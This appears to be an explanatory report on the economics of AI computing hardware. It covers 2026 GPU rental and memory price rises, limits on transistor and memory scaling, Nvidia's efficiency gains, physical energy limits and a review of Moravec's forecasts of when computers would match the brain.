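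| Chip | Asianet Newsable | *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | 160% | 143% |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 120% | 111% |
| H100 | 35% | 54% |
| A100 | "more", no figure | 9% |

The second column may contain a mix-up. Asianet Newsable also reports that rents were 9% to 143% higher than they would have been if chips lost value steadily over six years. The Russian account gives the same two numbers as its lowest and highest increases since January.

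Ornn's own publications help only a little. Its *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* records a 20% rise in the A100's short-term rent between March and September. That fits a 9% rise since January if rents fell first, and the Russian account does describe a dip in the first quarter, with H100 and B200 rents at one point about 23% below their January levels. For the newer chips, scattered readings of Ornn's index suggest that rents rose very sharply from that low point. Tunguz reports that the B200 went from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 about six weeks later. His figures for the price gap between the B200 and the H200 imply that the H200 rose from $2.03 to $3.15. FutureSearch's *January 2027* (2026) puts the H200 at $3.47 to $3.78 in mid-June, and Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* puts it at $6.53 late in the year. By these readings, the rent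 of an H200 more than tripled in about nine months.

Ornn has a business interest in this market, and so does Andreessen Horowitz, whose crypto fund led a $33 million investment in Ornn, as a16z crypto's *Investing in Ornn* announced. But other sources also report rising rents. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors in November that customers renewing multi-year rentals of Hopper chips had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). Rents for the B300, a newer Blackwell chip, had risen more than 60% since its introduction. Nvidia also benefits when its chips appear to hold their value, so the surveys by SemiAnalysis are probably the best independent evidence.

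No single figure represents the rental price of a chip. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared an index of completed H100 rentals, at $2.74 an hour, with a median advertised price of $3.53. The two figures cover different providers and dates, so the gap is not simply a discount. Prices also rose less for older chips than for newer ones. In *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, Sarı found that the median posted price of chips released since 2024 rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while that of chips from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60. An unknown part of the increase for newer chips came from changes in which models were on offer.

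### Memory prices reversed

Memory prices rose even faster than chip rental prices. The worldwide average price of DRAM reached $1.90 per gigabit (a billion bits), or about $15 per gigabyte, in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint figures reported by TechRadar. DRAM revenue was nearly $200 billion, twice as much as two quarters earlier, and almost all of the past year's growth came from higher prices. The contract price of a common chip, the 16-gigabit DDR5, rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. At those prices, the eight chips needed for 16 gigabytes, as much memory as a basic laptop has, went from $70 to $384.

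This broke with a decades-long decline in memory prices. In 1985, Gray and Putzolu priced a megabyte at $5,000. At $1.90 per gigabit, a megabyte costs 1.5 cents, about 330,000 times less before adjusting for inflation. Memory per dollar therefore grew by an average of 36% a year over four decades. The comparison is rough, because Gray and Putzolu's price was for memory installed in a Tandem computer and Counterpoint's is an average for chips and modules. Memory became 200 times cheaper in roughly the decade before 1997, which means a dollar bought about 70% more each year, so later progress must have been much slower.

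Memory prices had also jumped during the shortage of 2018, when server modules reached about $1 per gigabit, according to Counterpoint. Prices later fell to between 20 and 30 cents. The average in 2026 was almost twice the 2018 peak and roughly six to ten times the later low, so a dollar bought less memory than it had eight years earlier.

High-bandwidth memory was heading towards $4 per gigabit. But its share of DRAM revenue fell in the third quarter, even though its sales nearly doubled, because revenue from ordinary memory, which AI agents need, grew faster.

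If these prices lasted, they would push the ratio of memory to speed even further from Moravec's. If memory becomes 5.5 times as expensive and the price of speed doesn't change, the best ratio in the substitution formula falls by a factor of 2.3 if s is a half and 5.5 if s is one. But programmers would need years to make such a change, and few buyers would plan around a price they expected to be temporary. TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary DRAM would rise another 10% to 15% in the last quarter of 2026. The chairman of Transcend, which makes memory products, expected prices to level off but thought they were unlikely to fall.

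### Why chips can get cheaper while rents rise

A chip's rent depends on what customers will pay for an hour of its time, so the owner can raise it long after buying the chip, whose purchase price depends partly on what it costs to make. An H100 that cost $26,000 and runs around the clock for six years costs its owner 50 cents an hour, excluding the server, electricity and interest. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the hourly rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose by 65 cents. Someone who already owned an H100 could therefore raise its rent by more than the chip's whole hourly cost.

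New chips normally keep rents for older ones from rising. If a Blackwell chip does the same work at half the cost, customers have little reason to pay much for an old Hopper, and before late 2025 most people in the industry expected Hopper rents to drop as Blackwell arrived. But a cheaper alternative only limits the price if customers can get it. By spring 2026, SemiAnalysis reported, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Those who needed chips sooner had to compete for the old ones.

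Some old chips were also better value than their age suggests. Ornn calculated the hardware cost of generating a million tokens at 1 September rental prices. For gpt-oss-120b, which uses only 5.1 billion of its parameters for each token, the cost was $0.12 on a fully utilised A100 from 2020, $0.15 on a B200 and $0.27 on an H100. For an ordinary model with 70 billion parameters, the B200 was cheapest at $0.16, while the A100 cost $0.28. The A100 and H100 results for the first model come from different software set-ups, and the A100 result for the second is an estimate. Still, a chip with slow arithmetic can be competitive where arithmetic speed isn't the limit, and its price stops falling once renters notice.

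Expensive memory also raised chip rents indirectly. SemiAnalysis reports that AI server makers responded to the memory shortage by raising their prices by more than their costs had risen. Some companies that had planned to buy servers and rent them out then delayed or cancelled their orders. This left less capacity to rent just as demand from agents and from image and video generation was growing rapidly, which could raise rents even for chips that had already been built.

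Scarcity also raises the purchase price by increasing the seller's margin. Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter that ended in October 2026, so production costs were about a quarter of its revenue. If Nvidia had to accept a 50% margin, it could halve its prices without reducing those costs. Sold at production cost, the GB300 would offer about nine times as much performance per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price, compared with 5.9 times for Google's TPU v6e (arithmetic). This estimate is rough because the margin covers everything Nvidia sells, but it suggests that the TPU's advantage in Epoch's series comes mostly from Nvidia's profit margin.

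The rise in DRAM prices probably also came mostly from higher profit margins. Manufacturers sold only slightly more memory than a year earlier, and the production cost per bit is unlikely to have risen several-fold. Samsung, the largest of them, earned a record operating profit of 107.4 trillion won, roughly $80 billion, in the third quarter. Such price increases can disappear once new factories open or demand weakens, but until then buyers pay more, just as they would if production costs had risen.

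Kress said that the price per token of AI output had fallen nearly 60% since May, while hardware rents were rising. The savings must therefore have come from smaller or better-designed models, more efficient software, or sellers accepting less profit per token.

### Purchase prices in 2026

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a page of regularly updated estimates, still listed growth of 49% a year in performance per dollar in November 2026. But the underlying data end with 2025, because sales estimates for later quarters were incomplete. The data therefore exclude the steepest increases in memory prices and rents, and can't yet show whether a dollar bought more performance in 2026 than in 2025.

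The used market gives one reason for doubt. Multiplayer.it's *Le GPU non perdono valore* reports, citing the research firm Silicon Data, that second-hand B200s were selling for 158% of their original price. Epoch's method would miss such an increase because it keeps related chips at their launch prices. If all AI chips had become 58% more expensive and buyers had chosen the same mix as in late 2025, performance per dollar would have fallen to about its level at the start of 2025 (own calculation).

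Nvidia's accounts suggest that it probably did not raise new-chip prices that much. If production costs had stayed the same, such an increase would have raised the company's gross margin from 75% to 84%. The margin instead fell slightly, and Nvidia expected 71% to 72% for the following quarter as it shipped more of its new Rubin chips. Prices could have risen that much only if costs rose just as quickly, which is conceivable for some products because memory is expensive. More probably, Nvidia's prices rose less than prices on the used market, and buyers who could get new chips directly kept much of the improvement.

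Rubin could produce the next step in Epoch's series, much as Blackwell did in 2025. Its first production shipments brought in nearly $20 billion in the quarter to October, a little under a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Whether it improves price-performance depends on what customers paid, and no price estimates as careful as Epoch's earlier ones are available. Rental prices may fall sooner. Late in 2026, SpaceX, which rents out AI chips on short contracts, reportedly cut its price for small groups of Blackwell GPUs from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. It was also offering H200s for early 2027 at around $5 an hour, below Ornn's $6.53, after Anthropic declined to renew its lease on about 50,000 of them. One supplier's spare chips don't end a shortage, and $5 would still be more than twice what an H200 cost to rent in March.

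## What can make computation cheaper after transistors stop shrinking?

For decades, smaller transistors let manufacturers fit more of them on a chip "within a fixed cost, power and area", as *The future of computing beyond Moore's Law* (Shalf, 2020) describes it. The power benefit ended in the mid-2000s, and most of the cost benefit has gone since then. Transistors are still shrinking, but more slowly.

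### Why smaller transistors stopped saving power

Engineers call the power benefit Dennard scaling. Merritt, in *Heeding Huang’s Law*, traces it to a 1974 paper co-written by Robert Dennard of IBM. The energy a transistor needs to switch is proportional to CV², where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt) and V is the supply voltage. Suppose a manufacturer shrinks every dimension, and the voltage too, by a factor of k:

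- C falls by a factor of k and V² by k², so each switch takes 1/k³ of the energy.
- The transistor switches k times as often, so its power falls to 1/k².
- k² times as many transistors fit into the same area, so power per area stays the same.

With k at 1.4, each generation had twice as many transistors, running 40% faster on the same total power. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2018) show Apple's Power Macintosh going from 400 million cycles per second in 2000 to 1.8 billion in 2004, about when clock rates stopped rising quickly.

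Shrinking transistors stopped saving as much energy because the voltage could not keep falling. A transistor leaks some current even when it is off, and lowering its switching voltage by 60 thousandths of a volt raises the leak at least about tenfold. Supply voltages are still around 0.7 volts. If the voltage stays fixed, shrinking a transistor's dimensions by a factor of k cuts the energy per switch only by a factor of k, but fits k² times as many transistors into the same area. Power per area then rises by 40% per generation at the same clock rate, and doubles if the clock speeds up as before. Designers avoided overheating by keeping clock rates down and using the extra transistors for more processors working in parallel.

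New transistor shapes later solved the leakage problem but not the voltage problem. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculate that 80 billion older, flat transistors, the number in an H100, would lose 520 watts to leakage. The same number of newer transistors, whose control electrode wraps around the channel, would lose about a hundredth of a watt. But charging the wires also takes energy, and their capacitance per centimetre hardly changed between 2007 and 2022.

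### Logic shrinks faster than memory

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, calls its recent manufacturing generations N5, N3 and N2, or 5, 3 and 2 nanometres. These numbers don't correspond to the size of any part of the transistor. Density rose 1.6- to 1.7-fold from N5 to N3, according to Bits&Chips' *Going from N5 to N3, SRAM barely scaled at TSMC*. For N2, TSMC promises in *Logic* just over 1.15 times the chip density of N3, with either 15% more speed or 30% less power. At Moore's pace, density would have risen 2.8-fold in the roughly three years between those two generations.

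On-chip SRAM has improved less. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* reports that an SRAM cell, which holds one bit, takes up 0.021 square micrometres on both N5 and N3E, the main version of N3. TSMC's *Memory* gives the same size for N2. TSMC did fit 10% more SRAM into a given area on N2, reaching 38.1 megabits per square millimetre. LaPedus's *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* explains that this came partly from reducing the control circuits around the cells. Chips that relied on SRAM alone ran out of room because so little of it fits on a processor. Even if SRAM covered the whole of a processor as large as the H100's, it would hold about 3.9 GB, a quarter of what the smaller LLaMA 3 needs for its weights (arithmetic).

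DRAM cells are difficult to shrink for a different reason. Each cell stores its bit as charge in a capacitor, and a smaller cell still has to hold enough charge for the chip to read. Bailey reproduced industry projections that 16-gigabit memory chips would arrive by 2009, but 16 gigabits was still a common size in 2026. The projections were based on physically larger chips, which explains some of the error, but the cells clearly shrank much more slowly than manufacturers had expected.

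### Does a transistor still get cheaper?

While the old pattern lasted, the cost of making a transistor fell by 20% to 30% a year, according to the economist Kenneth Flamm. Milind Shah, Google's head of chip packaging, told an industry conference in 2023 that this decline had stalled at 28 nanometres, a chip generation from the early 2010s. The chip executive Zvi Or-Bach, who reported the remark, had said the same in 2014. His company develops three-dimensional chips, so he has a commercial interest in the claim.

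Bajarin (2026) thinks in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* that the cost per transistor is now rising. In his consultancy's model, a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 on N5 and about $11 on A16, the generation after N2. He is more confident that the cost is rising than he is in these amounts. A factory that can process 50,000 silicon wafers a month cost roughly $16 billion for N5 but will cost $28 billion to $30 billion for N2 and A16, partly because the new transistor design makes much of the old equipment obsolete.

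The best evidence against a long stagnation comes from the step before N2. SemiAnalysis reported rumours that N3E cost about 35% more than N5. If logic became 1.6 to 1.7 times as dense, that works out to 16% to 21% less per logic transistor. But a chip that was half logic and half SRAM on N5 would shrink by only 19% if logic became 1.6 times as dense and SRAM didn't change. At the higher price, it would cost 10% more to make. So those who say costs kept falling and those who say they stopped falling can both be right about N3E. They disagree less about N2. Even the rough estimates on the website Live in the Future, which show cost per transistor falling 27% at 3 nanometres, show a 22% rise at 2 nanometres.

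There is also a good argument that transistor costs hardly matter for AI chips at present. At Bajarin's $5.40 per billion, the H100's 80 billion transistors cost about $430, while the chip sold for $26,000 in 2025. Doubling the transistor cost would add less than 2% to the price. Makers of cheap phones and household electronics would find the same doubling much harder to absorb.

### Where Nvidia's gains came from

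Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, has broken down the improvement in the company's chips since the K20X of 2012. The table combines his breakdown for the H100, from *Hardware for Deep Learning* (NVIDIA, 2023), with his later one for the B200, from *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024).

| Source of gain in peak speed | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower number formats | 16-fold | 32-fold |
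| Instructions that do more work | 12.5-fold | 12.5-fold |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5-fold | 3-fold |
| Sparsity (skipping zeros) | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| Two large pieces of silicon instead of one | none | 2-fold |
| All combined (arithmetic) | 1,000-fold | 4,800-fold |

Dally rounds the last figure to 5,000. Performance per watt improved 1,250-fold, so the chip draws about four times as much power. By this count, manufacturing contributed less than 10% a year, but Dally measured only its effect on performance per watt. That leaves out the extra transistors that denser manufacturing supplied, which many of the other gains needed. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, finds that speed with 16-bit numbers grew 36% a year, and attributes this partly to rising transistor counts. That growth compounds to 40-fold in 12 years,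 excluding gains from narrower formats and matrix circuits.

Chips can compute with less energy by using numbers with fewer bits. A simple circuit multiplies two numbers by combining every bit of one with every bit of the other, which takes 1,024 combinations for 32-bit whole numbers, 256 for 16-bit and 16 for 4-bit. Halving the number of bits therefore cuts the energy for multiplication to about a quarter. The whole chip gains less because it also has to move numbers and add up results. Nvidia's B200, for example, is only twice as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones.

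Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so designers have to choose them well. In a talk at the National University of Singapore (*NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, 2026), Dally described weights that range from −0.8 to 0.8 but mostly lie close to zero. Spreading 16 values evenly over the whole range leaves gaps of about 0.11. Clipping the weights, so that everything beyond ±0.2 is treated as ±0.2, shrinks the gaps to 0.027. This makes the many small weights four times as accurate but introduces large errors in a few large ones. Dally says that good clipping makes four bits almost as accurate as six. Nvidia's 4-bit format also stores an 8-bit scale factor for every 16 numbers, which brings the real size to 4.5 bits per number.

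Going from 32 bits to four took three halvings, and only two more would reach a single bit. Dally expects useful formats well below four bits, though he conceded that the next step would be harder than the earlier ones. He also noted that compression can store some data in less than one bit per number. But compression mainly saves memory and bandwidth, not arithmetic. A chip can also store each number as its logarithm, which lets it multiply numbers by adding their logarithms. In Dally's 4-bit example, the largest rounding error with logarithms is 9%, compared with 13% for ordinary floating point. Addition becomes harder, but the chip can do most of the extra work once at the end of a long sum.

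**Specialised circuits** save energy by doing more arithmetic per instruction. A processor uses energy to fetch and decode each instruction before doing any arithmetic. On an older manufacturing process that Dally uses for comparison, this overhead is 30 trillionths of a joule (picojoules), while a 16-bit multiplication and an addition together take 1.5. Nvidia's matrix instruction does 128 such operations for 110 picojoules and incurs the overhead only once. The total per operation therefore falls from 15.8 to 1.1 picojoules, a 14-fold saving. Nvidia can't repeat this, because the overhead on its current chips is down to about 11%. If that figure is a share of the total, removing the overhead entirely would allow only about 12% more work per joule.

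Chips that can do only one task avoid most of this overhead too, but they risk becoming obsolete. Dally's example is DeepSeek's V3 model, which used a new method of finding relevant earlier tokens. A chip with the older method built into its circuits could not have taken full advantage of the new one.

**Sparsity.** Nvidia's chips can double their peak speed if two of every four weights are zero. Developers set the smallest weights to zero, retrain the model so that the remaining weights compensate, and store their positions. Dally and a colleague found in 2015 that they could remove most of a network's connections without losing accuracy, which suggests that sparsity could more than double speed. But the unneeded weights don't lie in a regular pattern, and Dally spent years on designs that handled irregular patterns badly. In 2024 he expected better sparsity, number formats and data movement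 to together improve efficiency another tenfold.

### Packaging, larger production runs and lower margins

The B200's second piece of silicon doubles the chip's speed, but it also roughly doubles the amount of silicon to pay for. Packaging, which joins separate pieces into one chip, saves money mainly when it lets manufacturers use smaller pieces. Suppose a wafer has one fault per 10 square centimetres, scattered at random. A piece of 8 square centimetres, about the size of the H100's processor, has a 45% chance of having no faults, while a piece a quarter as large has an 82% chance. Manufacturers who tested the small pieces and joined only the good ones would get 1.8 times as much working silicon from each wafer. The real saving is smaller, because joining the pieces costs money and manufacturers already sell large chips with the faulty parts switched off. Making the pieces even smaller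 would save little more, because most of the silicon would already work.

Larger production runs spread the cost of design over more chips. Dally estimates that designing a new GPU takes 3,000 person-years. At a hypothetical $500,000 per person-year, that is $1.5 billion, or $15,000 per chip if the company sells 100,000 and $300 if it sells five million. Nvidia's best-selling chips therefore already get most of this benefit, but a specialised chip with few customers could still become much cheaper if demand grew.

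Lower profit margins could reduce prices faster than any of these, by up to fourfold for Nvidia's chips, but only once. Epoch AI notes that Google and its partner Broadcom have begun selling TPUs directly to outside customers, which increases competition. But Bajarin expects strong demand for GPUs well into 2027 or 2028, with gross margins still around 75%.

### Why stacking does not make a byte of memory cheaper

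In a stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so many short vertical wires connect the layers that an HBM4 stack can move 32 times as much data per second as an ordinary DDR5 module. But every layer is still a separate DRAM chip, which takes at least as much silicon as it would in a flat module. The vertical wires need extra space, and assembly can ruin good chips. If, hypothetically, each layer had a 98% chance of surviving assembly, 85% of eight-layer stacks would work, but only 72% of 16-layer stacks would. Bajarin describes memory chips that pass their own tests but still produce many bad stacks. Late in 2026, HBM's price per gigabit was heading towards twice the DRAM average, although scarcity affected both prices.

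Flash memory shows how three-dimensional designs can make bytes cheaper. Manufacturers build many layers of cells on a single wafer and etch through them together, so adding a layer takes much less work than making another chip. DRAM is harder to build this way because each cell also needs a capacitor.

The new memory designs of 2025 and 2026 mostly offer more bandwidth, or more capacity for particular uses. A high-bandwidth flash stack should hold about ten times as much as an HBM4 stack with the same bandwidth. The 16-bit weights of the larger LLaMA 3 would fit in one flash stack but need three HBM4 stacks. However, reading all the weights to generate one token would take a calculated 85 milliseconds from the flash stack, compared with 29 from the three HBM4 stacks in parallel. Flash also wears out with repeated writing, so it is better suited to weights, which rarely change, than to the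 constantly growing key-value cache.

TSMC is working on memories that store bits as magnetic states or electrical resistance and keep them without power. It also describes designs that do some processing beside or inside the memory. These designs could save a lot of energy, since reading one 16-bit number from DRAM takes about 80 picojoules (at Ho and colleagues' figure of five per bit), more than an H100 uses for 100 operations. Neither technology yet offers a cheaper replacement for large amounts of DRAM.

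Bandwidth will still be worth paying for. Dally wants chips to generate 2,500 to 5,000 tokens per second for one user, compared with about 250 on Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A model with 70 billion four-bit weights takes up 35 GB. Reading all of them for each token, at 2,500 tokens per second, would require 87.5 terabytes per second, the combined bandwidth of about 11 B200s.

### How much better software can do

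*There's plenty of room at the Top* (Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) argues that future gains will have to come from software, algorithms and hardware design. Its best-known example multiplies two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns. Mytton reports in *Paper notes* that rewriting a simple Python program in C made it 47 times as fast, and full optimisation made it 62,806 times as fast. Schardl (2023), a co-author of the paper, shows the individual steps in a separate set of measurements in *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication*.

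| Version of the program | Time | Gain over the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 seconds | |
| Java | 2,387 seconds | 8.8-fold |
| C | 1,156 seconds | 2.1-fold |
| Loops in a better order | 178 seconds | 6.5-fold |
| Automatic optimisation by the compiler | 55 seconds | 3.3-fold |
| Loops running in parallel | 3.0 seconds | 18-fold |
| Matrices divided into smaller blocks | 1.3 seconds | 2.3-fold |
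| Compiler uses instructions that handle several numbers | 0.70 seconds | 1.9-fold |
| Programmer chooses those instructions by hand | 0.39 seconds | 1.8-fold |

Most of these versions do the same 137 billion additions and multiplications. Changing the order of the loops helps because the program then reads numbers stored next to each other in memory, and working in smaller blocks lets it reuse data instead of fetching it again. The last version reaches 42% of the computer's peak speed, so a perfect program could be at most 2.4 times as fast.

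AI developers can't expect another 60,000-fold gain, because their programs already use carefully tuned code for matrices. Intel's ready-made library did the same multiplication in 0.41 seconds, so a programmer could get nearly all of the improvement by calling it. Tuning software for new chips still helps. Dally reports that six months of software work made the H100 2.5 to 3 times as fast on a standard set of AI tests. Such gains recur with new hardware, but part of each gain is only speed that the old software left unused. On a newer computer with 48 processor cores, Schardl found that the compiler's best version reached less than 4% of peak speed, while a program rewritten by hand reached 58%.

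Leiserson and colleagues expect such gains to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns. Shrinking transistors sped up almost every program without anyone rewriting it, but software improvements help only the programs someone has worked on.

### The physical limits

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

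E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At 300 kelvin, or 27°C, this gives 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. (Ho and colleagues print 4 × 10⁻²¹, which omits the factor ln 2, but the difference is tiny compared with their other uncertainties.) An H100 uses 700 watts for 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 0.71 picojoules each. That is enough energy to erase about 250 million bits at the Landauer limit.

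Ordinary chips can't get close to that limit. A transistor needs perhaps 10 to 100 times the minimum energy to hold a bit reliably, each operation involves many transistors, and the wires between them also need charging. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated the lowest energy for a 4-bit operation as

energy = Q × N + c × L × N × V²

Q is the energy lost per transistor switch, N the number of switches, c the capacitance of a metre of wire, L the length of wire per switch, and V the voltage. The estimate uses ranges of 30 to 3,000 switches, 12.5 to 190 nanometres of wire per switch, and 0.1 to 0.6 volts. Calculating from the logarithmic midpoints of these ranges, transistors and wires each take about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules. Random sampling from the ranges gave a typical limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, or 0.0002 picojoules per operation.

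To compare this with the H100, they assumed that a 4-bit operation takes a sixteenth of the energy of a 16-bit one. On that basis, efficiency can still improve about 207-fold. GPU efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years, and at that rate the improvement would take 21 years. The 207-fold estimate could be off by about a factor of five either way, so 40-fold and 1,000-fold are both plausible.

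The B200 suggests that the assumed factor of 16 is too generous for real chips. At about 1,000 watts and 10 petaFLOP/s with 4-bit numbers and no sparsity, it uses 0.1 picojoules per operation, about 470 times the limit. A small Nvidia research chip, made with the same generation of manufacturing as the H100, used 0.01 picojoules per 4-bit operation, or about 50 times the limit. But half its input numbers were zero, and it ran at 0.46 volts, the bottom of its range. Low voltages require slow clocks, and this chip's clock ranges from 152 million to 1.76 billion cycles per second. Saving energy this way can therefore take up to 12 times as many chips for the same speed, which is uneconomical while chips cost much more than electricity.

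The estimate covers only conventional digital chips that turn the energy of each switch into heat. Reversible circuits, which recover much of that energy by charging and discharging slowly, could in principle do better, and so could some optical or analogue designs. Dally does not yet consider alternatives to silicon competitive. The estimate is optimistic for conventional chips because it counts only the short wires inside an arithmetic unit and leaves out the energy for fetching data from DRAM.

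The cost of energy limits how cheap computation can become. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 bought for $30,000 would use about $3,000 of electricity in five years at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If chips were free but no more efficient, computation would become only 11 times cheaper. If they were also 207 times as efficient, it would become about 2,300 times cheaper. Epoch found that computation per dollar of purchase price grew 49% a year, and at that rate computation would reach this limit in about 19 years (calculated from these figures).

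## How well have forecasts based on the cost trend turned out?

To forecast when computers would match people, Moravec needed the brain's speed and memory as well as a price curve. He estimated the brain's speed and memory from what biologists and robot builders knew in the 1990s. Most of his forecast can now be checked against machines that people can buy.

### From the retina to a $1,000 machine

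Moravec started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because researchers understood what it does and had written programs that do something similar. A million nerve fibres carry its output to the brain. Each one reports an edge or a movement in a small patch of the image, about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each such detection, so matching the retina takes

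1,000,000 detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second = 1,000 MIPS

Moravec took the brain to be 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. For memory, he multiplied 100 trillion synapses by one byte each and got 100 million megabytes, or 100 terabytes. By these estimates, the brain has one megabyte per MIPS, like the computers in his historical series.

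| Input | Moravec's figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fibres leaving the retina | 1 million | Anatomy |
| Images per second | 10 | Rough measurement |
| Instructions per detection | 100 | Experience with robot vision programs |
| Size of brain compared with retina | 100,000 times | Rough measurement of volume |
| Computing per unit of volume | Same throughout the brain | Assumption |
| Synapses | 100 trillion | Rough count |
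| Memory per synapse | 1 byte | Assumption |
| Price at which the machine makes economic sense | $1,000 | Assumption |

Even the size ratio is uncertain. Moravec describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. If it were a full square centimetre, its volume would be 0.05 cubic centimetres, and the 1,500-cubic-centimetre brain would be 30,000 times as large, not 100,000.

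The assumption that all brain tissue computes as densely as the retina matters more. Anders Sandberg, commenting alongside Hanson (1998) in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, pointed out that the retina is flat and highly specialised, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might do much more. He also noted that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. Sandberg thought this made Moravec's estimate one or two powers of ten too low, but scaling by neurons gives 1 to 10 million MIPS, which would make Moravec's estimate too high. Moravec replied that volume is a better guide than the number of neurons, since evolution can use two small neurons or one large one for the same resources.

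Moravec thought chess supported his estimate of the brain's computing speed. Deep Blue played about as well as Kasparov with the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec considered it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but nobody had measured that fraction. If the brain were ten times faster than Moravec estimated, a fraction of one three-hundredth would have fitted just as well.

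The date came from the price curve. In 1990, $1,000 bought 1 MIPS. Reaching 100 million MIPS for the same money takes 26.6 doublings, so a date in the 2020s requires a doubling every 13 to 18 months. Moravec believed that the doubling time had been 18 months in the 1980s and had fallen to 12 by the late 1990s. At 12 months, $1,000 would have bought 100 million MIPS by about 2017, but at the two-year pace of the decades after the war, it would not do so until 2043.

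### The earlier forecasts

Moravec had raised his target twice before. *Robot Predictions Evolution*, his 2004 account, lists his estimates of the brain's computing power as one trillion operations per second in 1974, 10 trillion in the mid-1980s and 100 trillion in 1998. The last increase came from comparing the retina and the brain by volume instead of by number of neurons.

Moravec's first dates were far too early. In 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could build the machine in about ten years for a few billion dollars. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) expected the price of computing to fall 100-fold in five years and another tenfold in the next five. A million dollars would then buy the equivalent of a million small computers, which he considered enough to match a person. By his own later figures, a million dollars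 in 1990 bought about 1,000 MIPS, roughly a thousandth of what he had expected.

The forecast in Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* did much better. He predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10 trillion operations per second before 2010, and that a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. In 2004, Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10 trillion operations per second. This met the first target six years early and at a lower price.

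### Does the brain really have the same ratio?

Whether brains and computers have the same ratio of memory to speed depends on how one counts memory and operations. In his 1978 essay, Moravec measured both in bits. He treated each neuron as either firing or not, so 40 billion neurons held 40 billion bits, and each could change a thousand times a second. Dividing memory by speed gives a time constant of a thousandth of a second. The same method gave 1.1 seconds for the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI research at the time. The brain and the computer therefore differed about a thousandfold by these figures, although Moravec reported twenty years later that they matched.

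Other estimates don't give a match either. Sandberg counted signals between groups of about 100 neurons and got 10¹⁶ events per second, while accepting one byte per synapse. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom estimated an upper limit of about 10¹⁷ operations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal.

| Estimate | Speed per second | Memory | Time constant |
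|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1978 | 4 × 10¹³ bits | 4 × 10¹⁰ bits | 0.001 seconds |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ instructions | 10¹⁴ bytes | 1 second |
| Sandberg, 1998 | 10¹⁶ events | 10¹⁴ bytes | 0.01 seconds |
| Bostrom, 1998, upper limit | 10¹⁷ operations | 5 × 10¹⁴ bytes | 0.005 seconds |

The last column is calculated. Moravec's one second could still be right, but it combines the speed needed by efficient programs that imitate whole groups of neurons with a memory size based on counting every synapse separately. A program that condensed the work of 1,000 neurons might well condense their memory too, so the match is most likely a coincidence.

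Bostrom instead used the ratio to work out whether speed or memory would hold back a simulation of the brain. A synapse passes on about 100 signals a second but probably stores only about one byte. He wrote that computers had always had about one byte of memory for each operation per second, so a computer fast enough to process every signal would have at least 100 bytes for each synapse. That would be more than enough, so forecasters could concentrate on speed. He recognised that Moravec's more efficient programs would reduce the need for speed a thousandfold, which could make memory the scarcer resource. But he expected similar shortcuts to reduce the need for memory at least tenfold.

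The argument was sound for the machines of 1998, but it fails for AI chips. About 100 H100s reach 10¹⁷ operations per second at peak and cost $2.6 million at their 2025 price. Together they hold 8 terabytes, about a sixtieth of the 500 terabytes required to store the synapses in Bostrom's estimate. Storing all 500 terabytes in such chips would take 6,250 of them and cost about $160 million, so memory would determine the price rather than speed.

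Running the simulation more slowly wouldn't help much. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* points out that a slower copy of a brain needs less processing but almost the same amount of memory, so slowing it down stops saving money once memory is the main cost. On AI chips, memory is already the main cost at full speed.

### How Moravec's target compares with 2026 hardware

Consumer prices in the United States roughly doubled between 1998 and 2026, so Moravec's $1,000 is worth about $2,000. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for personal computers launched in January 2025, had a list price of $1,999. It can perform up to about 105 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers, slightly above the target of 100 trillion.

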